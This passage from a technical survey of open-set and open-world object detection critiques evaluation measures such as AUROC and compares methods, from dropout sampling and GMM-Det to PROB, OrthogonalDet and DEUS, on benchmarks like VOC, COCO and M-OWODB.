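| Training data | OpenImages | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | 27% | 36% |
| BDD100K | 59% | 45% |

In the worst case, published AUROC figures covered only about 40% of the images. Training with VOS lowered the shares a little, to between 24% and 54%.

#### Known classes in the "unknown" images

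Step 2 is valid only if the second group of images contains no objects from known classes. Montoya and colleagues inspected the images and found such objects in many of them. For detectors trained on VOC, 106 images showed people or parts of people, 142 showed dining tables, and four contained objects from other known classes.

Some of this happened because the datasets use different labels. The VOC class list includes "person" and "dining table", but OpenImages has separate labels for a human face, arm or nose, and COCO annotators often marked the forks and pizza on a table but not the table itself. When a detector correctly found such a table, the test counted the detection as an error and penalized an added score that accepted it.

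Montoya and colleagues removed these images by hand, added new ones and sorted the result by similarity to the known classes:

- **Near:** 2,082 images for detectors trained on VOC, with objects such as zebras, bears, leopards, laptops and beds.
- **Far:** 2,117 images for the same detectors, with less similar objects.
- **Farther:** 3,568 images for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose street scenes have little in common with them.

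The groups only roughly match their names. The "near" group also includes spoons, carrots and cups because they are associated with dining tables, even though they don't look like tables. The "farther" results come from detectors with different training data and known classes, so more than distance changes between "far" and "farther". The "near" and "far" results can be compared more directly because they come from the same detectors.

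#### Found, mislabelled or ignored

Montoya and colleagues used annotated boxes for the unknown objects to measure what happened to each one. They counted an object as found if a box labelled "unknown" overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. They also divided A-OSE by the number of annotated unknown objects. The result, the normalised open-set error, is the share of unknown objects that the detector gave a known label, and it can be compared across test sets of different sizes.

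The detectors produced no box for most unknown objects. On average across detectors, the added scores identified about 14% of near unknown objects. In the farther group, this fell to about 3% for scores that use the logits, alone or with features, and to about 9% for scores that use only features or earlier network layers.

The appendix gives separate results for Faster R-CNN and two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The table below covers the COCO images, and each row uses the added score that found the most unknown objects. The last column is the remainder.

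| Detector | Group | Found as "unknown" | Given a known label | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | near | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| | far | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| | farther | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| YOLOv8 | near | 18.8% | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| | far | 12.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% |
| | farther | 4.8% | 0.1% | 95.1% |
| RT-DETR | near | 23.0% | 0.8% | 76.2% |
| | far | 6.8% | 0.4% | 92.8% |
| | farther | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

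For all three detectors, near objects were both found and mislabelled more often than far ones. This differs from image classification, where near classes are harder to detect. A classifier has to label every picture, so an unusual object gets a score that might show it is unusual. A detector can treat an unusual object as background, and its training encourages this for anything unlike the known classes. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the need to locate objects makes near ones easier to find.

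The added score can only relabel boxes that the detector has already returned. With softmax confidence, Faster R-CNN found 10.2% of the near objects and mislabelled 33.5%. With GEN, a score that measures how evenly the softmax scores are spread, it found 26.1% and mislabelled 14.3%. In both cases, more than half of the objects had no box. A lower confidence threshold would provide more boxes to relabel, but also more false ones.

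No score worked well on every detector. With the energy score, Faster R-CNN found 24.8% of the near COCO objects, but RT-DETR found none.

RT-DETR's figures in the table need a further caution. Montoya and colleagues started from a version that had already trained on COCO, so it had learned from labelled zebras, bears and beds before they became "unknown". The results on OpenImages suggest that this helped. With softmax confidence, RT-DETR gave a known label to only 2.9% of near objects in COCO images but to 24.6% of those in OpenImages. The image sources differ in other ways too, but the OpenImages figure is probably a better guide to classes that a detector has never seen. (Some classes in OpenImages, such as laptops, also occur in COCO, so even that figure may be flattering.)

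#### A high AUROC with almost nothing found

The clearest mismatch between the two kinds of measure comes from Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. On the farther OpenImages group, a score based on a layer of the region proposal network separated known from unknown boxes with an AUROC of 97.7%. Yet the system flagged only 3.4% of the unknown objects as unknown and mislabelled 0.6% as known classes. The remaining 96% or so had no box, so they did not affect the AUROC.

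Across all their experiments, Montoya and colleagues found moderate correlations, with absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70, between the older measures and most of the newer ones. AUROC therefore gives some indication of how many unknown objects a system finds, but it did not correlate with the precision of the "unknown" boxes.

That precision is reliable only if the annotations are complete. In the example above, only 16.5% of the boxes labelled "unknown" were on an annotated unknown object, but some of the rest may have been on real objects that nobody had marked. Liang and colleagues make the same criticism of tests based on COCO and VOC. AUROC does not need annotated boxes, so Montoya and colleagues keep it alongside the other measures.

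### What a useful measurement must report

A test of a detector should measure what share of the unknown objects it labels "unknown", what share it gives a known label, and what share it misses. The test also needs a rule for unknown objects that get two boxes. A cautious rule would count an object as mislabelled whenever a known-class box on it passes the threshold, because another program may act on that box.

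Users can use these shares to estimate the effect of unknown objects in their own setting. In the earlier example, suppose the 15 false detections came from 50 unknown objects, with at most one box per object. The detector then mislabels 30% of the unknown objects. With 150 unknown objects and the same number of known ones, it would make about 45 such errors, lowering precision to 80/145, or 0.55, and raising wilderness impact to 0.45. This estimate works only if the new objects are about as confusing to the detector as those in the test, so results for near and far objects should be reported separately.

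The results for known classes must come from the same threshold and settings as the results for unknown objects. Otherwise a detector can appear safe because it labels most objects of a known class, such as cows, as unknown. Since users choose different thresholds, a report should cover a range of them. It should also give the number of false "unknown" boxes per image, measured on images in which annotators have marked every object that the evaluation counts.

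Finally, the report should state whether the unknown classes appeared in the training images, with or without labels, and whether any earlier training included them. If a detector such as RT-DETR was first trained on COCO, testing it on COCO's zebras measures how well it handles a class removed from its class list, which is easier than handling one it has never seen.

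## Rejecting known labels on unknown objects

When a detector labels an elephant "cow", it has still placed a box around the elephant. One group of methods starts with the detector's boxes and uses a second score to decide whether to accept each label, delete the box or relabel it "unknown". This score can come from repeated runs of the detector, from its logits or features, or from a second network.

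### Dropout sampling

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Developers normally disable it after training. In their work on robotics, Miller and colleagues left it on in the detector SSD, so that each pass over a picture used a slightly different network. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the detector up to 42 times on the same picture.
2. Group boxes from all the passes if they overlap each other with an IoU of at least 0.95.
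3. Average the softmax scores in each group. The result is a list $q$ with one score per class.
4. Compute the entropy $H(q) = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$, which is high when the scores are spread over several classes, and reject the group if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a detector makes two passes over an elephant and scores cow, horse and sheep at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). The entropies are 0.39 and 0.52. The average is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.86, so a detector that rejects entropies above 0.64 would accept either pass alone but reject the average. If "cow" scored 0.96 in every pass, its average would also be 0.96 and the detector would keep the wrong label. Averaging therefore helps only when the wrong label changes between passes.

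Miller and colleagues tested this on 30,000 rendered indoor images from SceneNet. The table shows each version at the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Version | F1 | Open-set errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 | 16.5% | 32.8% |
| SSD with an entropy test, one pass | 0.227 | 12,638 | 16.0% | 39.2% |
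| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | 0.270 | 20,991 | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| Dropout sampling, 42 passes | 0.309 | 32,034 | 27.8% | 34.7% |

With 42 passes, the detector had 68% higher recall than plain SSD but also made 75% more open-set errors, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that sampling reduces them. More passes find more known objects, which raises F1, so the best threshold for F1 is lenient and also accepts many boxes on unknown objects.

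With a stricter threshold, dropout sampling loses its extra recall. At the same F1 score as plain SSD (0.220), it made 8,225 open-set errors with 10 forward passes and 9,256 with 42, about half of plain SSD's 18,331. Dropout sampling's recall was 12.3 percentage points higher than plain SSD's at equal precision, and its precision was 15.1 points higher at equal recall.

Plain SSD is a weak baseline, however, because it has no entropy test. Adding an entropy test to a single pass reduces the errors to 12,638 at a similar F1, so repeated passes account for only the rest of the improvement. Repeated passes are also too slow for a moving car, since one pass took 0.05 seconds and 42 take about two seconds.

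#### Merging boxes from different passes

The IoU limit of 0.95 is strict because a limit of 0.8 often merged boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes. Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, compared this rule with other ways of grouping boxes. They trained SSD on the VOC classes and ran it 20 times per image. They took near unknown objects from COCO images without any VOC classes, and distant ones from underwater scenes.

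For each method at its best threshold, the table gives the average of two error rates: the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong ones accepted. Each column covers a different kind of wrong detection.

| Grouping | Errors on ordinary VOC images | Distant unknown objects | Near unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no grouping | 22.7% | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| IoU of at least 0.95 | 22.2% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
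| IoU of at least 0.95 and same top label | 21.6% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Clustering by corner position (HDBSCAN) | 21.3% | 12.7% | 22.7% |

Requiring the same label worked best on unknown objects, even though it separates the "cow" and "horse" boxes from the example above, so their disagreement no longer raises the entropy. This version also discards any group with only one box, which removes a label that appears in a single pass. Poor grouping removed nearly all the benefit for near unknown objects, the kind a robot is most likely to meet.

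### Modelling the logits of known classes

A detector can avoid repeated passes if it has a description of its normal output for each class. GMM-Det, which Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) describe in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, builds this description from the logits.

GMM-Det adds a term to the training loss that sets the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves undetermined. The term gives each class a target point, with a positive value $\alpha$ for the class itself and $-\alpha$ for every other class, and penalises the distance between an object's logits and the target for its class. With $\alpha = 5$ and cow as the first of three classes, the target for cow would be (5, −5, −5).

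After training, the developer collects the logits of training objects that the detector located and labelled correctly. A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of $M$ bell-shaped clouds, then describes the logits of each class. For a new box with logits $l$, the program computes the log-likelihood under each class $i$:

$$\ln p_i(l) = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_{ij}\, \mathcal{N}(l;\, \mu_{ij}, \Sigma_{ij})$$

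Here $\pi_{ij}$, $\mu_{ij}$ and $\Sigma_{ij}$ are the weight, centre and spread of cloud $j$. If the log-likelihood is below a threshold for every class, the program rejects the box. Several clouds per class worked much better than one round cloud, perhaps because a class such as "chair" covers many shapes and viewing angles.

Miller and colleagues removed every training image that contained an object from an unknown class, so the detector had not learned to treat those objects as background. The table gives the share of correct detections that Faster R-CNN keeps when the threshold lets through 5% of its wrong labels on unknown objects. In the third test, a person holds household objects up to a robot.

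| Score | VOC, 5 unknown classes | COCO, 30 unknown classes | Robot images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 47.2% | 57.1% | 30.5% |
| Entropy | 48.7% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Five detectors combined, entropy | 55.0% | 60.0% | 32.1% |
| GMM-Det | 70.2% | 69.5% | 54.7% |

GMM-Det is clearly the best of the four, and it adds about 3 milliseconds to the 36 that Faster R-CNN takes per image. Combining five detectors took 208 milliseconds. Each percentage is relative to a detector's own errors, so absolute counts are a useful check. With at most 100 open-set errors on the COCO test, GMM-Det kept 1,720 more correct detections than the ordinary detector. Still, rejecting 95% of the wrong labels also rejects about 30% of the correct ones on VOC and COCO, and 45% on the robot images.

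The developer also has to choose the threshold without seeing the unknown objects. Miller and colleagues suggest using known objects with wrong labels as a substitute, but a cow that the detector mistakes for a horse may produce quite different logits from an elephant. Because GMM-Det uses only the logits, it accepts an elephant as a cow if its logits match a typical cow's, even if earlier layers of the network responded differently to the two animals.

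### Training with artificial outliers

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) uses the features from the layer before the logits, and it changes the training so that the detector sees something other than known objects. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, illustrate the problem with a moose that a detector trained on street scenes confidently gives a known label. Photographs of every possible moose are impossible to collect, so they generate feature vectors instead of pictures:

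1. For each class, compute the average feature vector of 1,000 recent training objects. Also compute how the features vary around these averages, using one covariance matrix for all classes.
2. Draw 10,000 random vectors from the resulting bell-shaped distribution and keep the least likely one. This "virtual outlier" lies at the edge of the class.
3. Compute logits for the outlier with the detector's last layer, and from these the energy $E$ (here with a learned weight for each class).
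4. Train a small network $\phi$ to turn the energy into a probability that the object is known, $p = 1/(1+e^{\phi(E)})$.

The extra loss is that of an ordinary two-class classifier, with known objects $x$ on one side and virtual outliers $v$ on the other:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\ln p(x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 - p(v)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The detector trains on this loss too, which changes its features and logits. At test time, it outputs its usual boxes, each with a value of $p$. A developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the known boxes.

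For Faster R-CNN trained on VOC, with unknown objects taken from COCO images, softmax confidence accepted 71% of the unknown boxes at that threshold, the energy score 57% and VOS 48%. Average precision on the known classes did not fall. VOS is an improvement, but it still accepts nearly half of the wrong labels, so it is of limited use on its own.

The choice of outliers mattered a great deal, as Du and colleagues found when they replaced their own with others:

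| Outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score of the ordinary detector) | 83.7% |
| All regions that training treats as background | 63.5% |
| Random noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| Virtual outliers (VOS) | 88.7% |
| Real photographs, using outlier exposure | 90.2% |

Using background regions as outliers gave worse results than using no outliers. Du and colleagues think these regions are too similar to the known objects, and many of them do contain part of one. Using plain noise as outliers gave almost half of VOS's gain over the ordinary detector, so sampling at the edge of each class explains only part of the benefit.

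Virtual outliers surround the known classes, but an elephant that the detector confuses with a cow may have features well inside the cow region. If so, training the detector to reject the elephant would also make it reject cows. The test also leaves out unknown objects without a box, which Montoya and colleagues found to be common.

### Learning an "unknown" output without unknown examples

*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduces OpenDet, which gives the detector an "unknown" label. The method is based on the idea that known objects form dense clusters in feature space and unknown ones mostly fall between them. It makes two changes to Faster R-CNN's training.

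One approach compares each object's features with 256 stored examples per class. It pulls the features of objects in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, which should leave more empty space between the clusters.

The second adds an output for "unknown" and trains it on known objects and background, which seems contradictory, since "unknown" is the wrong answer for all of them. OpenDet avoids the contradiction by training the output to come *second*. For a training object of class $c^*$, it removes the correct class from the softmax and computes the share of "unknown" among the remaining outputs:

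$$p'_u = \frac{e^{l_u}}{\sum_{j \ne c^*} e^{l_j}}$$

The loss is $-w \ln p'_u$, where the weight $w = p_{c^*}(1 - p_{c^*})$ is largest when the correct class's score $p_{c^*}$ is 0.5. OpenDet applies this loss only to a few regions where the detector's predictions are uncertain, alongside the ordinary loss, which keeps the correct class's score highest.

Suppose a detector gives a cow logits of 5 for cow, 2 for horse, 1 for sheep, 1 for background and 0 for unknown. In a softmax over the classes other than cow, "unknown" gets 0.07. Raising its logit to 3 increases this to 0.61, while cow still comes first in the full softmax with a score of 0.82. If an elephant then gets the same logits except for a cow logit of 2.5, "unknown" comes first. But if the elephant's cow logit is also 5, the detector still labels it a cow.

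Han and colleagues trained detectors on VOC and tested them on images with 20 additional COCO classes:

| Detector | Open-set errors | Wilderness impact | AP, known | AP, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, threshold 0.05 | 15,118 | 18.4% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, threshold 0.10 | 11,941 | 18.8% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Dropout sampling | 12,868 | 17.0% | 58.4% | 5.1% |
| OpenDet | 11,286 | 15.0% | 58.8% | 14.9% |

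OpenDet made 25% fewer open-set errors than the ordinary detector, but raising the ordinary detector's threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 alone removed 21%. OpenDet's lower wilderness impact and its average precision on unknown objects are better evidence for the method, because a higher threshold improves neither. Its average precision on unknown objects fell to 4.4% with 60 additional classes instead of 20.

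Han and colleagues also report that, as a side effect, OpenDet labels some badly placed boxes on known objects "unknown". Per-class NMS does not remove these boxes because the good box on the same object has a different label, so the output can show one cow as both a cow and an unknown object.

### Checking boxes with a second network

OCSI-Net (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Proposals*) builds on OpenDet and decides once for each cluster of boxes whether the object is known or unknown. It links boxes whose IoU is at least 0.6 into clusters, crops the area each cluster covers and passes the crop to DINOv3, a large pretrained image network. A small classifier turns DINOv3's features into logits for the known classes, and OCSI-Net uses an energy-type score to decide whether the region is known. If it is, OCSI-Net deletes the "unknown" boxes in the cluster. Otherwise it deletes the boxes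 with known labels.

In Hosoya and colleagues' tests, OCSI-Net's average precision on unknown objects was 40.5% for birds, 38.6% for animals, 19.8% for vehicles and 13.0% for traffic signs. Its gain over OpenDet ranged from about 3 points for traffic signs to 13.5 for birds. The plain FCOS baseline did better than OCSI-Net on unknown animals but much worse on known ones.

OCSI-Net also changes OpenDet's training, giving 2.2 times the weight to boxes that fit an object only moderately well. On birds, this change alone raised average precision on unknown species to 35.3%. Adding the cluster decision raised it another 5 points with DINOv3, but less than 1 point with ResNet-50, an older network. Most of the cluster decision's gain therefore seems to come from DINOv3's features, and the "unknown" species may have been in DINOv3's training data, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

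Making one decision for a whole cluster can also spread a mistake. If a rider's box overlaps a donkey's box with an IoU above 0.6, both boxes fall into one cluster, and classifying the cluster as "unknown" deletes the rider's correct "person" label. If the cluster is classified as "known", two conflicting labels on the donkey, such as "cow" and "horse", both remain.

*RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each box separately with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It combines CLIP's features for the box with those for the whole image, then compares the result with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", one per known class. If even the best match is weak, RUNA treats the object as unknown. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tried turning the similarities into softmax scores, but the highest raw similarity separated known from unknown objects better. This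 fits the earlier observation that softmax discards the overall strength of the evidence.

After training on ten examples per class, RUNA accepted 31% of the unknown boxes in the VOC and COCO test described above, compared with 47% for VOS. However, CLIP was very probably trained on captioned images of elephants, so they are unknown to the detector but not to the network that checks it. This is no drawback for a user, but we can infer little from the result about objects that neither network was trained on.

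### Negative-Aware Norm

Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, propose that a standard detector, trained on many varied classes, may already contain clues about whether a box holds *any* object. To find them, they use the Negative-Aware Norm (NAN), a measure originally designed for image classifiers. For a feature vector $z$,

$$\lVert z \rVert_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i \text{ above } 0}$$

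The vectors (4, −1, −1, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have absolute values that add up to 8. The first has two positive entries and a norm of 4, while the second has four and a norm of 2. The norm is therefore high when a strong response is concentrated in a few active units.

The norm was computed from the last layer of Deformable DETR, trained on all 80 COCO classes. Unknown objects looked much more like background than like known objects when measured by confidence, but were slightly closer to known objects when measured by the norm. This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because the norm was also high for small fragments and for boxes along the edge of the image.

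The complete system, NAN-SPOT, feeds the norm, the confidence, and the box's size and position into a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The forest outputs an objectness score. A box with confidence above 0.25 keeps its known label. A box with lower confidence is labeled "unknown" if its objectness score is high and background otherwise.

Training NAN-SPOT's forest takes about a minute, compared with 140 to 476 GPU-hours for the four open-world detectors in the comparison. However, NAN-SPOT needs a trained detector and about 400 images in which annotators have marked the unknown objects. GMM-Det, VOS and OpenDet don't need such images.

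#### COCO-Open

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues re-annotated COCO-Mixed, an existing set of images with known and unknown objects. They removed ambiguous pictures, such as one of a bowl of soup in which each vegetable might count as an object, and marked objects that the original annotations had missed, such as traffic cones. The new version, COCO-Open, has 890 images and 1,853 annotated unknown objects, up from 433.

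| Detector | AP, known | Unknown recall | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7% | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| CAT | 49.9% | 9.6% | 4,131 |
| PROB | 48.4% | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.6% | 37.5% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3% | 39.2% | 308 |

Recall here is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is stricter than the figures for NEST. On the old annotations, NAN-SPOT had a recall of 48.1% and only 104 open-set errors. The detector and nearly all the images are the same, so the older figures were better mainly because most unknown objects had no annotation.

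The norm contributes little. Removing it lowers unknown recall from 39.2% to 37.4%, about the same as PROB and Hyp-OW, while removing the confidence lowers recall to 34.7%. Much of the result therefore comes from the other inputs and from the labelled unknown objects in training.

NAN-SPOT also does not correct confident mistakes, because confidence alone decides whether a box keeps its known label. An elephant that scores 0.96 for cow keeps that label whatever its norm. The system is more useful for an elephant that scores 0.08, which an ordinary detector with a higher threshold would drop.

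### Objects without a box

None of these filters can label an object if the detector produced no box for it. Faster R-CNN returned no box for about 60% of the near unknown objects in Montoya and colleagues' COCO images, so even a perfect filter could have labelled only about 40% of them "unknown".

A developer can raise this limit somewhat by supplying more boxes. Repeated passes sometimes find objects that a single pass misses, and NAN-SPOT keeps low-confidence boxes that a threshold would normally remove.

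A filter that deletes rejected boxes leaves more objects without a box. Relabelling the rejected boxes "unknown" avoids this, but produces extra "unknown" boxes when the filter wrongly rejects known objects.

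## Detecting unknown objects and labelling them as unknown

Instead of filtering boxes afterwards, open-world detectors change the training, so that the detector itself looks for objects outside its class list.

### The open-world task

Joseph and colleagues defined the task in 2021 as a cycle:

1. The detector knows $C$ classes. It labels objects of these classes and gives every other object the label "unknown".
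2. A person looks through the unknown objects, chooses $n$ new classes of interest and supplies labelled examples.
3. The detector learns the new classes without retraining on all the old data. It now knows $C + n$ classes, and the cycle starts again.

The third step is hard because a network that trains only on new classes quickly forgets the old ones. In one test, Faster R-CNN's average precision on its first 20 classes fell from 56.2% to 4.1% after it learned 20 more. Further training on stored examples, at least 50 per class, raised it to 51.1%.

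The standard benchmark is M-OWODB, one of the three used in NEST's tests. Each of its four tasks adds 20 classes. The first task has the VOC classes. The second adds elephant, bear, zebra, giraffe and truck, along with outdoor objects, accessories and appliances. The third adds sports equipment and food, and the fourth adds furniture, electronics, and kitchen and other indoor objects. S-OWODB puts all the animals in the first task, so it cannot test whether a detector trained on cows but not elephants labels an elephant as unknown.

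Neither benchmark tests the whole cycle. *PROB* (Zohar, Wang and Yeung, 2022) points out that each new task comes with a full set of labelled examples, whatever the detector found before. For example, a detector that missed every elephant in the first task still receives labelled examples of elephants in the second.

### What the missing labels cost

Ordinary training treats unlabelled objects as background. *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (Zhao, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on its own benchmark, which also uses COCO classes. In the first task, Faster R-CNN placed a box, with any label, on 20.5% of the unknown objects. A version also trained with labels for the unknown classes placed a box on 71.0%. Most of the objects missed by the first version were therefore large and visible enough for this kind of detector to find.

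Adding labels for the unknown classes would make them known, so open-world methods need a substitute for those labels. Some estimate which unlabelled regions probably contain objects. Others learn from known objects what objects have in common, or change which regions the detector processes and how it represents them.

### Pseudo-labels

ORE, Joseph and colleagues' detector, builds on Faster R-CNN. During training, it labels as "unknown" the proposed regions with the highest objectness among those that do not overlap an annotated object. These guessed labels are called pseudo-labels.

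ORE also keeps an average feature vector, or prototype, for each known class and one for "unknown". An extra loss pulls an object's features towards the prototype of its own class and pushes them at least $\Delta$ away from the other prototypes. Suppose $\Delta$ is 10 and a cow's features are 2 away from the cow prototype, 7 from horse and 12 from "unknown". The loss is 2 for the distance from cow, plus 3 because horse is 3 closer than $\Delta$, and "unknown" adds nothing because it is more than $\Delta$ away.

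After training, ORE computes the energy of each detection from its logits. It fits one Weibull curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, using a small set of held-out images in which both kinds are labelled. If a detection's energy is more likely under the curve for unknown objects, ORE labels the object as unknown.

On the first task of the benchmark, ORE gave a known label to 8,234 unknown objects, compared with 13,396 for Faster R-CNN. Without the energy test, ORE mislabelled 12,064. Most of the improvement depended on this test, which used labelled unknown objects.

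The quality of pseudo-labels depends on the rule used to choose them. Choosing high-scoring regions without annotations may pick out an unknown object, such as an elephant, but it may also pick out a shadow or half a cow. OW-DETR, a transformer detector from 2022, instead chooses the five unmatched predictions in each image where the network's early features respond most strongly. It chooses five however many unknown objects the image contains, even if there are none.

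Zhao and colleagues tried to remove bad guesses by checking them against Selective Search, an older algorithm that groups neighbouring areas by colour, texture, size and shape. This raised the share of located objects labelled "unknown" from 16.4% to 22.9%, but the share of unknown objects located rose only from 20.6% to 21.2%.

Better pseudo-labels can greatly improve unknown recall. When Ammar and colleagues used MAVL, a large network trained on images and text, to produce ORE's pseudo-labels, ORE's unknown recall on VOC and COCO images rose from 7.5% to 50.2%. However, MAVL raises the same problem as CLIP did for RUNA. Zohar and colleagues note that such networks have been trained on much larger datasets with many additional classes.

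### Labelled unknown objects in ORE's validation data

Zhao and colleagues argued that ORE's energy test breaks the rules of the task, since its validation images reveal what unknown objects look like. They tested ORE with and without it on the first task of their benchmark. In the table, unknown recall is the product of the other two columns:

| Detector | Unknown objects located, any label | Share of these labelled "unknown" | Unknown recall |
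|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ORE without the energy test | 20.7% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| ORE | 20.4% | 38.0% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' detector | 21.2% | 42.9% | 9.1% |
| Faster R-CNN trained with all labels | 71.0% | 96.8% | 68.8% |

The energy test more than doubled ORE's unknown recall, entirely by improving the labels. None of the three open-world versions located many more unknown objects than plain Faster R-CNN did.

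Han and colleagues also found that ORE kept training the detector itself on the validation images. When they froze the detector's parameters during this step, average precision on known classes fell from 58.5% to 54.0%, and ORE labelled many known objects as unknown.

Later comparisons, including the one by Zohar and colleagues, therefore use ORE without its energy test. Under the stricter rule, developers have no labelled unknown objects for choosing their settings, so NEST's developers hid some known classes and treated them as unknown.

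Zhao and colleagues also criticised the test images. Some were near-duplicates, and the VOC images had labels for only 20 classes, so a correct "unknown" box on a traffic light counted as a mistake. Their own benchmark uses only COCO images and excludes duplicates and 48 images with incomplete labels.

### Objectness learned from known objects

PROB avoids guessing which regions contain unknown objects. It assumes that all objects, known or not, share features that distinguish them from background, and it learns these from the known ones. The method builds on Deformable DETR, which represents each of its predictions by a feature vector $q$. PROB splits the score for a label $l$ into two factors, where $o$ is the event that the prediction covers an object of any class:

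$$p(l \mid q) = p(l \mid o, q) \times p(o \mid q)$$

An ordinary classification output supplies the first factor. For the second, PROB uses a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a constant $\tau$:

$$p(o \mid q) = e^{-\tau d^2}, \qquad d^2 = (q-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (q-\mu)$$

Training alternates between two steps. PROB first estimates the centre and spread of the cloud from all the predictions in a batch, including those on background. It then adjusts the network to reduce $d^2$ for predictions that match an annotated object, which moves those predictions towards the centre. Training doesn't push the other predictions away from the centre, so an unlabelled elephant in a training image doesn't count as a negative example for objectness.

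Suppose $\tau$ is 1.3, the value used in the published tests, and $d^2$ is 0.1 for a cow, 0.4 for an elephant and 3 for a patch of grass. Their objectness scores are then 0.88, 0.59 and 0.02. The low score removes the grass whatever its label, while the elephant remains.

PROB's objectness factor, like YOLO's, can be high for any object, so it does not correct a wrong label. PROB reduces the confusion between unknown objects and background, but it still relies on the classification factor to separate elephants from cows.

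On the first task, PROB found 19.4% of the unknown objects, compared with 7.5% for OW-DETR. It mislabelled 5,195 unknown objects as known, about half of OW-DETR's 10,240. When Zohar and colleagues removed the step that pulls known objects towards the centre, PROB's objectness became essentially random. Unknown recall rose slightly, to 21.1%, because the detector labelled many background patches "unknown" and recall does not count false boxes. Average precision on known classes fell from 59.5% to 39.3%.

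*Decoupled PROB* (2025) identifies a conflict in this design between learning objectness, which draws the features of all objects together, and learning classes, which pushes the features of different classes apart. It estimates objectness at an earlier layer to reduce the conflict, and raises unknown recall on the first task to 20.3%. It also shows that known classes easily crowd out unknown ones. When PROB chose its starting predictions by class score, unknown recall fell from 19.4% to 14.5%, while precision on known classes barely changed.

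### Random boxes and separated features

A network that learns to propose regions from known objects may propose few regions on anything else. RandBox, from 2023, starts from randomly placed boxes instead. It still relies on pseudo-labels. During training, it ranks boxes by the sum of their scores for all the known classes and "unknown", then labels the highest-ranking unmatched boxes "unknown". Its unknown recall on the first task was only 10.6%, although NEST's developers found that most unknown objects got a box in a modified version of RandBox.

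OrthogonalDet, published in 2024, extends RandBox by computing objectness only from the feature vector's length and class scores only from its direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have direction (0.6, 0.8), so they get the same class scores, but their lengths are 5 and 10, so their objectness may differ. An object can therefore have high objectness even if its vector doesn't point towards any known class. The final score is the product of the objectness and the class score. Unknown recall on the first task rose to 24.6%.

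#### Energy-based separation

In *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, Heo, Park and Park (2026) describe DEUS, which builds on OrthogonalDet. They argue that earlier methods define unknown objects only by their poor fit to known classes, and that background also fits those classes poorly. DEUS therefore gives unknown objects their own region of feature space.

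It uses 128 fixed vectors of length 1, with the same angle between every pair. Half of them stand for "known" and half for "unknown". For a feature vector $f$, DEUS computes a score for each half:

$$s_k = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{64} e^{w_i \cdot f}, \qquad s_u = \ln \sum_{i=65}^{128} e^{w_i \cdot f}$$

Training pushes $s_u - s_k$ below a negative margin for annotated objects and above a positive margin for pseudo-labelled unknown objects. Another loss keeps both scores low for background.

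For example, suppose four unit vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, so the dot product of any two is −1/3. The first two stand for "known" and the other two for "unknown". If a cow's features are three times the first vector, the four products are 3, −1, −1 and −1, which gives $s_k = 3.02$ and $s_u = -0.31$. The difference $s_u - s_k$ is −3.33, far on the known side. Features of zero would give a difference of zero, on the border between known and unknown.

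In tests on the first task, adding this separation raised unknown recall from 36.8% to 65.1% and barely changed average precision on known classes. DEUS still learns "unknown" from pseudo-labels, so it can separate only the kinds of object that its labelling rule selects. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that unknown objects that resemble known ones remain difficult.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

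The table gives results for the first task of M-OWODB. Average precision is the mean over the 20 known classes.

| Detector | Year | Unknown recall | AP, known | Unknown recall, corrected data | AP, known, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE, no energy test | 2021 | 4.9% | 56.0% | – | – |
| OW-DETR | 2022 | 7.5% | 59.2% | – | – |
| PROB | 2022 | 19.4% | 59.5% | 28.3% | 66.4% |
| RandBox | 2023 | 10.6% | 61.8% | – | – |
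| OrthogonalDet | 2024 | 24.6% | 61.3% | 36.3% | 65.1% |
| Decoupled PROB | 2025 | 20.3% | 59.8% | – | – |
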